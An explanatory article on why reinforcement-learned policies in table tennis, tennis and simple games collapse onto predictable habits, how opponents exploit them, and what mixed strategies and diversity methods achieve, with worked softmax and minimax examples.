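# Predictable learned policies in competitive robots and games: how they arise, how opponents exploit them, and what diversity and randomisation do about it

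## What it means for a learned policy to be predictable

In robotics and game playing, a policy is the rule a machine uses to choose its actions from what it observes. A learned policy is one that a computer has developed through practice, usually in the form of a neural network. It is predictable when an opponent can forecast its next action well enough to prepare for it. In *Acquiring Diverse Skills using Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Experts*, Celik, Taranovic and Neumann (2024) argue that a table tennis player who can meet similar incoming balls with a backhand, a forehand or a smash has an advantage because the opponent finds the strike harder to predict.

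Most club players would agree, but Celik and colleagues offered the claim as a reason for their work and did not test it. In their experiments, a simulated robot arm hit balls to set spots on the far side of the table, with no opponent. Whether the claim holds for machines depends on the policies that training produces and on how well an opponent can exploit them.

### One stroke of a rally

In reinforcement learning, the designer expresses success as a number, the reward, and the agent learns by trial and error how to get more of it. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as specifying the agent's goal instead of its behaviour.

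In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to play table tennis this way. When the opponent hits the ball, the policy receives an observation of 21 numbers that give the ball's last five measured positions, where the robot and the opponent stand, and where the robot aimed its previous shot. The policy's action is to choose one of nine regions on the far half of the table (three depths by three widths). A separate controller, already trained to strike a ball, works out the swing and moves the robot's 29 joints. The reward is plus 1 if the robot wins the point, minus 1 if it loses, and 0.02 for each legal return. Early in training, there is also a small bonus for landing the ball in the chosen region.

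While it is still learning, the policy has no single answer to an observation. It has nine probabilities, one per region, and draws from them. If a draw turns out better than expected, the learning algorithm makes that choice more probable in similar situations; if it turns out worse, less probable. Each adjustment in Dong and colleagues' training used 32,768 such decisions. In symbols, the algorithm searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

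$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at decision $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for slightly less. At first the opponent followed simple fixed rules, aiming every ball at the middle of the table or scattering its shots at random. Then an older copy of the policy itself took over as opponent, and the researchers replaced it with a newer copy every 50 adjustments. This is self-play, practice against copies or earlier versions of oneself.

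Once learning stops, the policy is frozen, so the same observation always produces the same action or the same action probabilities. In their simulated matches, Dong and colleagues had the frozen policy always pick the region with the highest probability. This makes the policy deterministic, meaning that each observation leads to exactly one action. A stochastic policy instead draws each action at random according to the probabilities.

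Deterministic does not quite mean predictable. A deterministic policy with 21 inputs can look lively from across the table, since the ball never arrives twice in the same way, and an opponent has to work out what the policy responds to before forecasting anything. Conversely, a stochastic policy that aims left nine times in ten is easy to forecast. The usual measure of how spread out a policy's choices are is entropy,

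$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a),$$

which is zero when the policy always does the same thing and about 3.2 bits when nine regions are equally likely. What counts in a match is the entropy that remains *given what this opponent knows*. The same frozen policy can baffle a newcomer and hold no surprises for someone who has played it fifty times. Dong and colleagues' policy, for instance, tended to aim away from where the opponent stood and away from its own last target. An attentive opponent might well notice both habits, though the researchers did not train or coach one to try.

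### The opponent as a second agent

When the opponent also learns, the training problem becomes a game. A table tennis point is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In such a game, "the best policy" has no meaning until the opponent is specified. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) state formally in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that a player can maximise expected reward directly only against a particular opponent or a known distribution of opponents. Game theory provides terms for what a player can aim for instead.

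A **best response** is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent. If the opponent returns every serve short to the forehand, the best response is to step in early and attack there.

A **mixed strategy** chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. A player who serves long one time in four, with no pattern, is using a mixed strategy.

An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. At equilibrium, the server goes long just often enough that the receiver does equally well standing back or standing close, and the receiver mixes the two stances so that the server cannot gain by changing how often they serve long. The value of the game is the average result when both sides play this way, which is zero between players of equal ability.

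**Exploitability** is how far a strategy's result against a best response falls below that value. Writing $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for player 1's expected result and $v$ for the value, the exploitability of $\pi_1$ is

$$v-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2').$$

Rudolph and colleagues work with a pair of policies and average the shortfall over both seats, so that $v$ cancels:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\pi_1'}J(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big].$$

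Suppose two players are equally able, and one studies the other for a month and then wins 70 percent of the points. The studied player now averages $0.3-0.7=-0.4$ per point, so their exploitability is at least 0.4. It could be higher, because a better-prepared opponent might win 80 percent. In small games, a computer can find the true best response and so calculate exploitability exactly. Rudolph and colleagues did this for five games, including hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe. For a robot at a real table, results against actual opponents can give only a lower bound.

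### Foreseeable, blind, exploitable

People tend to call a policy predictable whenever a clever opponent has found a way to beat it. This runs together three different faults.

A policy's play can be foreseeable without the policy having a blind spot of its own. Dong and colleagues matched their learned policy against some very simple rules, one of which, Center, aimed every ball at the middle of the table. Anyone could forecast Center's shots after a few strokes, but it had no special weakness against any kind of incoming ball, because it used the same frozen stroke controller as the learned policy.

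A blind spot is a kind of situation that a policy handles badly, whether or not anyone foresaw its action. Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, may have had a mild one. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, said that Ace answered complex spin serves with complex spin, but returned a plain "knuckle" serve with a simpler ball that Takenaka could attack on the next stroke (Onmanorama, 2026). Ace was otherwise hard to anticipate. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to it in December 2025, called it "very hard to predict", and Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes deliberate variation in its play, at first by sampling from a bank of different networks. Takenaka did foresee that a plain serve would bring a plain return, but such a return is easier to attack even for a player who doesn't expect it, so the weakness counts as a blind spot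 if Takenaka's explanation of those wins is right.

A policy can be highly exploitable even when its shots are unpredictable and its strokes are sound. Random, another of Dong and colleagues' simple rules, aimed at the nine regions at random, regardless of the state of play. An opponent could not predict its shots, and its strokes were as sound as the learned policy's, but it still lost 82 percent of the points. Both sides used the same controller, and the researchers balanced table ends and first receiver, so even play would give each side 50 percent. A best response to Random must therefore win at least 32 percentage points more than that. Presumably Random sent too many balls to places the opponent could easily reach.

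Predictability is only one of the things that can add to a policy's exploitability. Sometimes it adds nothing, as when one shot is best whatever the opponent does. Dong and colleagues' third rule, Away, aimed at the region farthest from the opponent, so an opponent who knew the rule could forecast every shot. Away still took 27 percent of the points against the learned policy, compared with 18 for Random and 11 for Center. These figures show that unpredictability alone is a poor substitute for aiming well. They don't measure how much predictability hurts a policy, because the learned policy had met Center and Random at the start of its training and had no explicit model of its opponent with which to study Away during a match.

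### The choice and the body

An opponent can predict a shot by knowing what the player tends to choose or by seeing the player's body prepare for it.

For the penalty shootout against Argentina at the 2006 World Cup, the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann had notes on where each Argentinian was likely to shoot (*On the Influence of Action Preference on Female Players' Gaze Behavior*). These notes described the players' choices, so he could have used them without watching the run-up, whereas body cues help even against an unfamiliar opponent. For example, a right-handed tennis player whose ball toss peaks further to the left is probably about to serve wide (*Returning Serve in Tennis*). Researchers test such cues by stopping a video when the racket meets the ball and asking viewers where the shot will go. Jalali, Martin and colleagues (2019) report in *Information Accrual From the Period Preceding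 Racket-Ball Contact for Tennis Ground Strokes* that viewers in earlier experiments of this kind did better than chance.

Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, compared the two sources, body movement and history of play. Seventy-six people in motion-capture suits played rock-paper-scissors in pairs, 300 games per pair. From the swing of the wrist alone, a statistical classifier identified the coming move 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Yet the history of play was much more useful for explaining who won. Players did best when their moves matched those of a simple model that learns from past wins and losses, and when the wrist and the history pointed to different moves, following the history worked better. Players whose moves fitted the wrist cue won slightly less often, which Keck and colleagues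 attribute to the noisiness of such cues in fast play. Rock-paper-scissors has three moves and no ball to reach, so the balance may well be different in table tennis.

A robot's movements can hide a predictable choice of shot or reveal a random one. The Olympic medallist Miu Hirano, who lost to the robot Ace in April 2026, told Sony AI that it gets into position early, stops and only then hits, which makes the direction of the ball hard to guess. Moving this way would hide even a policy that always made the same choice, until the opponent had seen enough balls land. Conversely, a robot might choose its target completely at random but turn its shoulder the same way before every shot to the left. The entropy of its choice, given what the opponent had seen, would then be high before the swing and close to zero by the time of contact.

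Robotics uses the word "predictable" in its own sense, which can cause confusion. When a robot works alongside people, its motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of an arm reaching for one of two side-by-side objects. A straight path is predictable but leaves the target in doubt until late, while an early swerve to one side is less efficient but more legible. Exaggerating a movement can therefore make it more legible but less predictable, a trade-off that also appears in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026). In a contest, the opponent does not know the goal, so legibility is the closest equivalent to a body cue, and a competitor should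 have as little of it as possible, unlike a robot that helps people.

### The argument for variety

With these terms in place, the reasoning behind the claim about varied strokes comes out as four steps:

1. Training for reward alone settles on one way of playing a given ball.
2. An opponent who faces the frozen policy for long enough can learn what that way is.
3. Knowing it wins the opponent points that would otherwise have gone to the policy.
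4. Having several good ways to play the same ball, and varying them unpredictably, removes that gain.

The argument needs all four, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

According to Celik and colleagues, training settles on one solution because most policies for continuous movement produce a single bell curve centred on one motion, and so can discover only one behaviour. Dong and colleagues' policy did not have this limit, because it could assign probability to several of its nine regions at once. It still gave only one answer per observation in matches, because the researchers had it choose the most likely region.

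Whether opponents learn a policy's habits depends on how much they see it play. The professionals in the 2026 matches that Sony AI reported were new to Ace, so their results are weak evidence of how professionals would do against it after a month of preparation.

A prediction must also come early enough to act on. Etaat, Kalaria and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence in *LATTE-MV* that this is possible. They trained a model on 73,222 exchanges from videos of professional matches to forecast a shot before the opponent hit it. Giving these forecasts to a simulated robot arm raised its return rate against fast balls from 49.9 to 59.0 percent. The forecasts also drew on the opponent's posture and the course of the point so far, so the result does not show how much an opponent would gain from knowing a policy's habits alone.

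Variety helps only if the alternative shots are nearly as strong as the favourite. Otherwise the player gives up more by using them than the opponent gained from foresight. Random varied its shots as much as any policy could and lost heavily. Sony AI sought strong alternatives for the 2026 version of Ace, training a single network in nine skills (three directions by three kinds of spin) and sampling among them during matches to make the robot less predictable. Ace then beat seven ranked professionals. But the team had also enlarged the network, trained it on stronger players' shots, fitted more powerful motors and sped up ball detection. It published no matches in which the same robot played without the variety, so the wins can't be credited to variety alone.

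## Why training for reward settles on one way of playing

The argument for variety starts from the claim that a policy trained only on reward settles on one way of playing a given ball. Several separate causes contribute to this. The reward gives no credit for having a spare stroke, the learning rule magnifies small preferences, the usual network output can represent only one kind of movement, and practice against an opponent with fixed habits favours whatever beats those habits. Fixing one of these causes can leave the others in place.

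### Reward gives no reason to keep a second answer

If a robot practises against an opponent whose habits never change, and observes everything that affects the outcome, the opponent is effectively part of its environment. The problem is then a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, fixed probabilities for what follows each action, and a reward. If the sets of states and actions are finite, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in the same state.

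The proof is short. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the total reward the robot can expect if it plays action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ afterwards. By the standard definitions, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) set out in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, the value of a state is a weighted average of these numbers:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

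When a policy randomises, its expected reward is an average of the $Q$ values of the actions it might play, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. A robot with an optimal randomised policy can therefore play the action with the highest $Q$ for one step, then return to the old policy, without lowering its expected reward. The same is true if it makes this switch at every later step. A robot that always switches follows a deterministic policy, and that policy is also optimal.

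The formula also shows that an optimal policy can randomise only among actions that tie for the highest $Q$. If a forehand wins 60 percent of points and a backhand wins 58, the robot wins 0.02 fewer points on average each time it plays a backhand instead of a forehand. If both win 60 percent, a robot that mixes them scores the same as one that can no longer play a backhand, so the objective does not reward keeping both strokes.

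Against an opponent who learns, the problem is no longer fixed, because a stroke's chance of winning depends on how often the robot has used it. Hidden information can also make randomness useful. A robot that cannot tell two places apart, but needs to turn left in one and right in the other, may get stuck for ever if it always turns the same way, while choosing at random would free it. Much practice in simulation, however, is against a frozen opponent, which keeps the problem fixed by design.

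### A gap of two points in a hundred

An objective that is indifferent to variety would do little harm if learning left existing variety alone. It doesn't, and the smallest possible example shows why. Let a robot answer one kind of ball with a forehand that wins 0.60 of points or a backhand that wins 0.58. The policy keeps a score for each stroke, $\theta_F$ and $\theta_B$, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of a forehand is

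$$p=\frac{e^{\theta_F}}{e^{\theta_F}+e^{\theta_B}},$$

and the expected result is $J=0.60p+0.58(1-p)=0.58+0.02p$.

Policy-gradient methods move each score in the direction that raises $J$. For a softmax policy, the slope of $J$ with respect to the score of action $a$ is the action's probability times its advantage over the current average, $\pi(a)\,(r(a)-J)$. For the forehand this comes to $0.02\,p(1-p)$, and for the backhand to the same amount with a minus sign. Let $d=\theta_F-\theta_B$ be the forehand's lead. One update with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the lead by

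$$\Delta d=0.04\,\eta\,p(1-p).$$

This is positive as long as both strokes have some probability, so the lead never shrinks. It also can't level off, because if $d$ approached a finite limit, $p(1-p)$ would stay above some positive number, and each update would add at least a fixed positive amount, eventually carrying $d$ past the limit. The lead therefore grows without bound and $p$ tends to one. The same argument holds for any positive gap, not just 0.02.

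What the gap does control is speed. Treating the updates as continuous and starting from an even split gives

$$e^{d}+2d-e^{-d}=0.04\,\eta\,t$$

after $t$ updates. With $\eta=0.4$, the rate that Mei and colleagues use in their proofs, the forehand reaches a probability of 0.90 after about 830 updates, 0.99 after 6,800 and 0.999 after 63,000. A gap of 0.002 would make each of these ten times as long. Real training runs therefore stop with a little backhand left over, though a policy that always plays its most probable choice, as Dong and colleagues' did in matches, never shows it.

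A real learner has no access to the figures 0.60 and 0.58 and has to work from points won and lost. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that a softmax policy still converges on the best action, with probability one, when it learns from one sampled reward at a time. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended this guarantee to any constant learning rate. Convergence can be very slow, though. A policy that starts with the better forehand at 1 percent needs about 6,800 updates to get back to even. In the 2023 simulations, where the best of ten actions started at 2 or 3 percent, there were long flat stretches before the best action took over. If training stops during such a stretch, the policy is left favouring a worse action.

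### An exact tie

If both strokes win with probability 0.60, the advantage $r(a)-J$ is zero for each, so the average update is zero whatever $p$ is. Only chance outcomes of individual points can then change the policy.

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, adjusts the scores after each point in proportion to the reward. A won forehand adds $2\eta(1-p)$ to the lead $d$, a won backhand subtracts $2\eta p$, and a lost point changes nothing. Forehand wins occur with probability $0.6p$ and backhand wins with probability $0.6(1-p)$, so the changes cancel on average and $d$ wanders at random.

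The policy changes quickly near an even split and slowly near the extremes. From an even split with $\eta=0.4$, a single won forehand raises the forehand's probability from 0.50 to 0.60. At 0.99, a won backhand lowers it only to 0.978, and the robot wins a point with a backhand only about once in 170 points. The policy never settles permanently on one stroke, because a walk with no average drift and steps of limited size cannot head off to one side forever, but the gaps between changes of favourite grow longer and longer. If training stops at an arbitrary late moment, the policy will probably play one stroke almost every time, even though the other is just as good.

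*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this noise to genetic drift, the process by which a gene variant with no advantage can spread through a population by chance. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of samples used for each update, so drift would be slow in training with batches as large as Dong and colleagues'. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) uses a drift equation from population genetics, under which a language model's policy settles on one correct solution or a small subset of them. Real strokes are seldom exactly equally good, but when the difference between them is small and the batches are also small, chance can outweigh that difference for a long time.

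Inferior options make ties less stable. If there is a third stroke that usually loses, the average $J$ lies below 0.60 while that stroke still has some probability. Both good strokes then gain at each update in proportion to how often the policy plays them, so the more frequent one gains more. Mei and colleagues (2023) call this "self-reinforcing" and describe it as what happens at ties in general, although the effect is zero when the two tied strokes are the only options. A controlled experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) met the conditions for this effect, using a softmax policy with three correct outputs and all other outputs wrong. Nearly all the probability ended up on whichever correct output the policy had favoured at the start.

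Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable under this objective. Their central equation describes how the odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change, where $a_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

For the forehand and backhand with unequal chances, the right-hand side is the $0.04\,p(1-p)$ found above. It is zero when all options are exactly tied, so "inevitable" is too strong for that case unless there is noise.

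In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, an agent moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. When trained with GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models, the agent put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for spreading its choices. When the researchers divided each outcome's reward by how often that outcome had come up, the agent visited all four regions, and its distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

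### One peak for two strokes

The softmax policy chooses from a list of actions, but robot joints take continuous commands. The usual policy for these commands is a Gaussian, a bell curve with a single peak, whose centre and width the network sets for each observation.

Suppose a forehand needs a racket setting near $+1$ on some scale and a backhand a setting near $-1$, with little tolerance around either:

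$$r(a)=e^{-(a-1)^2/0.08}+e^{-(a+1)^2/0.08}.$$

A very narrow Gaussian centred on $+1$ earns an average reward of 1.00. One centred halfway between the strokes can earn at most 0.24, with a width of about one unit, because most of its draws fall where neither stroke works. A Gaussian policy would therefore lose about three quarters of its reward by keeping both strokes, while a policy with two narrow peaks could use both without losing any.

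*Specializing Versatile Skill Libraries using Local Mixture of Experts* by Celik, Zhou and colleagues (2021) and *Categorical Policies* by Islam and Huber (2025) make the same complaint about such policies as Celik, Taranovic and Neumann. A Gaussian policy can also fail by averaging different behaviours. When it learns from recordings in which some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, it may steer into the obstacle, as *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Something similar can happen when it learns from reward. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a test with goals placed symmetrically around the agent's starting point. The Gaussian policy barely moved, while a diffusion policy set off towards different goals. A diffusion policy builds each action by refining random noise, so its action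 distribution can have several peaks.

A more flexible policy does not solve the problem on its own. *PolicyFlow* (2026) reports a similar test with six goals, in which a Gaussian policy reached only some. Two methods with more flexible policies, DPPO and FPO, also reached only a few, probably because neither included any reward for spread.

*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) separates the two causes more cleanly. It started with a policy that already reached all four equally good goals and continued training it for reward. One method, DSRL, dropped to a single goal at once, and another, DPPO, drifted to a subset. The paper's new method preserved several goals when it held the policy close to where it had started, but fell back to one when it allowed more movement. Because the starting policy could already represent all four goals, a lack of peaks cannot explain the loss,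 and pressure from reward and the learning rule is the more likely cause.

A policy with one peak per command can still produce more than one stroke. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) gives a constructed example in which an agent drew a fresh Gaussian action at every step. Its 128 runs from the same start split around both sides of an obstacle, because small random deviations early on grew into separate routes. A robot that sends its joints a new command a hundred times a second could, in principle, drift into a forehand on one ball and a backhand on the next. Celik, Zhou and colleagues' robot draws the settings for a whole swing at once, so deviations cannot build up this way during a swing. The effect also depends on the noise, so a robot that always plays the centre of the bell curve in a match will take the same route whenever conditions are identical.

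### The robot that only played forehands

Gao, Graesser and colleagues at Google gave an early demonstration of collapse in table tennis in *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They trained a simulated arm on two sliding rails to return balls thrown to both sides of the table, with no opponent. They used evolutionary search, which tries random changes to the network's weights and moves towards the changes that score well. After 15,000 updates, the robot returned 23.6 percent of balls on its forehand side and 0.8 percent on its backhand side. Video confirmed that it played only forehands.

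This differs from the loss of a spare stroke, because a working backhand would have earned the robot far more reward, so the objective favoured variety. The search got stuck because, at that stage of training, refining the forehand earned more reward than the first clumsy attempts at a backhand, and this left the robot with a weakness across half the table.

Gao and colleagues tried several remedies. Success rates are in percent, and all rows but the last show the state after 15,000 updates.

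| Training | Forehand side | Backhand side |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rewards only | 23.6 | 0.8 |
| Added reward for the right arm pose | 28.4 | 6.3 |
| Added reward for the right pose and penalty for the wrong one | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Basic rewards, balls only near the two edges of the table | 32.6 | 0 |
| Full sequence of stages | 78 | 81 |

Rewarding the right pose was not enough, because the robot could still gain more by improving its forehand. Penalising the wrong pose produced two-sided play, though the robot could hardly land a ball at that stage. Throwing balls only to the outer edges made things worse, although it should have made the two strokes easier to tell apart. The robot never touched a ball on its backhand side.

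The successful training sequence began with the pose reward and penalty on the whole table. The researchers then added a reward for sending the ball close to the far side, switched to a looser pose reward, restricted the throws to the edges and gradually widened them again. After further training with a slightly different mix of rewards, one two-sided policy collapsed into holding a backhand pose for every ball and twisting the arm's shoulder to reduce the penalties. A hand-written rule that chose between separately trained forehand and backhand policies returned 94 percent of balls, compared with 80 percent for the best single network.

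This kind of collapse is not peculiar to policy-gradient methods, since it also occurred with evolutionary search, which does not follow the gradient derived above. With the remedy, the final policy used different strokes for balls on the left and balls on the right, but Gao and colleagues did not aim for two different strokes to the same ball.

### What the practice opponent lets through

When training includes an opponent, the reward also depends on that opponent's weaknesses. Wang, Hodgins and Won (2024), in *Strategy and Skill Learning for Physics-based Table Tennis Animation*, built simulated players with five skills: forehand and backhand drives, forehand and backhand pushes, and a forehand smash. A strategy controller observed both players and the ball, then picked a skill and a landing spot. It trained against one of two opponents that did not learn. One chose skills and targets at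 random, and the other imitated choices from 20 minutes of broadcast matches.

A controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning won about 64 percent of points against either of two opponents. It used fewer skills than a controller trained by Wang and colleagues' own method, and it sent its shots to one small region of the table. Their method plays many points, trains a network to imitate the ones it won, and repeats. The resulting controller spread its shots over the table much as human players do. It won about 68 percent of points against the same two opponents, and between 53 and 58 percent when it played the reinforcement learning controllers directly.

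Wang and colleagues attribute the result to reinforcement learning falling into a local minimum and overfitting to its opponent. The opponent cannot be the whole explanation, because both methods trained against the same two opponents. The learning rule probably matters as much. Copying won points also favours the better stroke, but only slightly in each round. If a forehand wins 0.60 of its points and a backhand 0.58, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the forehand by 0.60/0.58, or about 1.03, so twenty rounds would shift an even split only to about 66–34. The imitating network also has a random input, which lets it produce different outputs for the same situation.

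The same simulation also showed collapse in the choice of strokes. Two earlier methods, ASE and CASE, first learned to imitate recorded human movements and then practised hitting balls for reward. When told which of the five skills to use, ASE used the right one 38 percent of the time and CASE 47 percent, and they often played a forehand when told to play a backhand. Wang and colleagues' controller, which has a separate network for each skill, used the right one 76 percent of the time.

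An agent can also win nearly every match while hardly varying its play. *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (Mohan, 2025) describes an agent trained in a tennis simulator that models scoring and fatigue but not ball flight. The simulator uses a table of probabilities that each type of shot wins the point, loses it or keeps the rally going. The agent won 98.2 percent of 500 matches against an opponent of medium skill. It hit around nine in ten of its serves flat and wide, blocked about 94 percent of returns, and played a defensive lob on about 62 percent of rally shots. By Mohan's rough figures, professionals block 20 to 30 percent of returns and lob 5 to 15 percent of the time.

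The method was value-based, not a policy gradient. The network estimates the value of each shot and the agent plays the one with the highest estimate, so it is deterministic once exploration stops. Mohan gives several reasons for the defensive style, one of which is that the simulated opponent has no memory, so the agent "faces no penalty for being predictable". That explains why nothing stopped the agent from repeating itself, but not why it chose lobs.

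The reward function probably explains why the agent lobs so often. Before adjustments for fatigue and other factors, the agent wins 55 percent of rallies made up only of lobs and 56 percent of those made up of neutral groundstrokes, so groundstrokes are marginally better for winning points. But the agent also received 0.05 for every shot that kept the rally going, and a rally of lobs lasts about nine shots on average, compared with six for groundstrokes. The extra reward more than makes up for the lost points. Mohan also argues that the reward function penalised lost points more than it rewarded won ones, but this is hard to reconcile with the published values of minus 1 for a loss and plus 1, with added bonuses, for a win. An earlier version of the agent lobbed even more often and lost 99 matches out of 100, so frequent lobbing was not a sign that the agent had found a winning style.

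When a policy trains against a copy of itself, its opponent changes as it learns, so the policy may cycle between habits instead of settling on one.

### How regular the result really is

All these findings describe either what a policy does with one observation or its overall mix of shots. A tally of favourite shots may not be enough to forecast the next one when the policy's choice depends on the situation. Mohan's agent attacked with about three in ten of its rally shots. It had no randomness in evaluation, so those attacks must have come from changes in the state of play, such as fatigue, score and the length of the rally. Gao and colleagues' final policy likewise switched strokes with the incoming ball.

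Different training runs can settle on different habits. When several options are about equally good, early luck and the starting weights determine which one the policy settles on, as in the softmax experiment, where the policy ended up choosing only the option it favoured at the start. Knowing how one robot plays may therefore be little help in predicting another trained by the same program with a different random seed.

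The theorem about deterministic policies does not imply that an optimal one is simple. Suppose a forehand and a backhand earn exactly the same expected reward on every ball. A policy could then choose between them by whether the fourth decimal digit of the ball's height is odd or even. This policy would be deterministic and optimal, and no human opponent could predict its choices. But training is unlikely to find such a rule by accident, because the rule earns no extra reward and neural networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs.

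Training by imitation can also narrow play. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) studied language models that learned simple board games by imitating good moves. The models lost more variety than their gain in accuracy required, and showing them several optimal moves for each position reversed only part of the loss.

Among the policies in these studies, Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning controller looks the easiest to predict, since its shots kept landing in the same part of the table. It also lost most of its points against the more varied controller. But that rival had trained only against the random and video-based opponents, so it could not have learned to exploit the habit before they met. Its wins show that it played better, but not how many more points it could have won by exploiting where the ball would land.

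## When being predictable costs points

A robot that always plays the same shot may lose anywhere from none to nearly half of the points it would otherwise win, depending on how well the opponent can exploit knowing what is coming. A game with two choices on each side is small enough for us to work out the loss in full.

### Aiming and leaning

A robot aims each shot left or right. Its opponent cannot wait to see where the ball goes, so they lean left or right at the same moment. The robot's chance of winning the point is:

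| | Opponent leans left | Opponent leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot aims left | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Robot aims right | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose the robot aims left with probability $p$, drawing afresh for every shot. Its chance of the point is

$$0.3p+0.7(1-p)=0.7-0.4p$$

if the opponent leans left, and

$$0.8p+0.4(1-p)=0.4+0.4p$$

if they lean right. An opponent who knows $p$ will lean whichever way gives the lower number. As $p$ rises, the first number falls and the second climbs, so the robot does best where they meet, at $p=0.375$. It then wins 55 percent of points whichever way the opponent leans.

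The same reasoning applies to the opponent. If the opponent leans left with probability $q$, the robot wins $0.8-0.5q$ by aiming left and $0.4+0.3q$ by aiming right. Both equal 0.55 when $q=0.5$. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, so the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium, and the value of the game is 0.55.

The robot aims left less than half the time because left is the riskier shot. A correct lean cuts its chance by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3, but takes only 0.3 off a shot to the right. Here is how four policies do against each lean:

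| Robot's policy | Against a left lean | Against a right lean | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Always right | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Left 37.5 percent of the time | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The exploitability figures would double if points were scored as plus 1 and minus 1. The coin toss has the highest entropy of the four but is still slightly exploitable, because it plays the risky shot too often.

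Now suppose the opponent has a habit of leaning left only 40 percent of the time, perhaps because they prefer their forehand. Aiming left then wins 0.60 and aiming right wins 0.52, so a robot trained on reward against this opponent will learn to aim left every time. The gap of 0.08 is four times the gap between the forehand and the backhand in the earlier softmax example, so the same learner, starting from an even split, would aim left 99 percent of the time after about 1,700 updates instead of 6,800.

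Training has found the best policy against that opponent, with a 0.60 chance of winning each point, compared with 0.55 for the equilibrium strategy. But once the opponent notices and leans left every time, the robot's chance drops to 0.30. Over a whole match, always aiming left beats the equilibrium strategy only if more than five sixths of the points are played before the opponent notices.

A very small bias in the practice opponent is enough to produce this. Against someone who leans left exactly half the time, every policy wins 0.55, so reward alone does not favour 37.5 percent over any other frequency. If the opponent leans left 51 percent of the time, aiming right wins 0.553 and aiming left 0.545, so a reward maximiser will learn to always aim right.

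### What the minimax theorem guarantees

If the robot had to announce one fixed choice before each point, it would choose right and win 0.40 of the points. If the opponent had to announce a lean instead, they would choose left, and the robot would aim right and win 0.70. When both players are limited to fixed choices, going second is therefore worth 0.30 of a point.

Mixing removes this advantage. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies,

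$$\max_{x}\min_{y}\;x^{\top}A\,y\;=\;\min_{y}\max_{x}\;x^{\top}A\,y\;=\;v,$$

where $A$ is the table of results and $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities with which the two players choose their strategies. On the left, player 1 announces $x$ and player 2 replies with full knowledge of it. On the right, player 2 goes first. The theorem is that both come to the same number, the value $v$. A player with the right probabilities can therefore publish them and lose nothing, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret until the opponent has committed.

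Some games of simultaneous choices don't require mixing. If the robot's chance of winning in the bottom right cell were 0.85 instead of 0.4, aiming right would be better against either lean. Even if the robot announced its aim and the opponent leaned left in response, the robot would still win with probability 0.70. *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) gives two conditions under which the only equilibrium of a two-by-two game is mixed: the hitter always does better by hitting away from the lean, and the receiver always does better by leaning towards the shot.

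### Why tennis is not like chess

Only games of imperfect information can require a player to mix, or choose actions at random. Rudolph and colleagues include any game in which players have different information or act simultaneously. In poker, where cards are hidden, a player who bets only with a strong hand reveals it by betting. In rock-paper-scissors, where players move simultaneously, every deterministic policy is as exploitable as a policy can be. Some value-based learning methods can produce only deterministic policies, so more training cannot make them safe in such a game.

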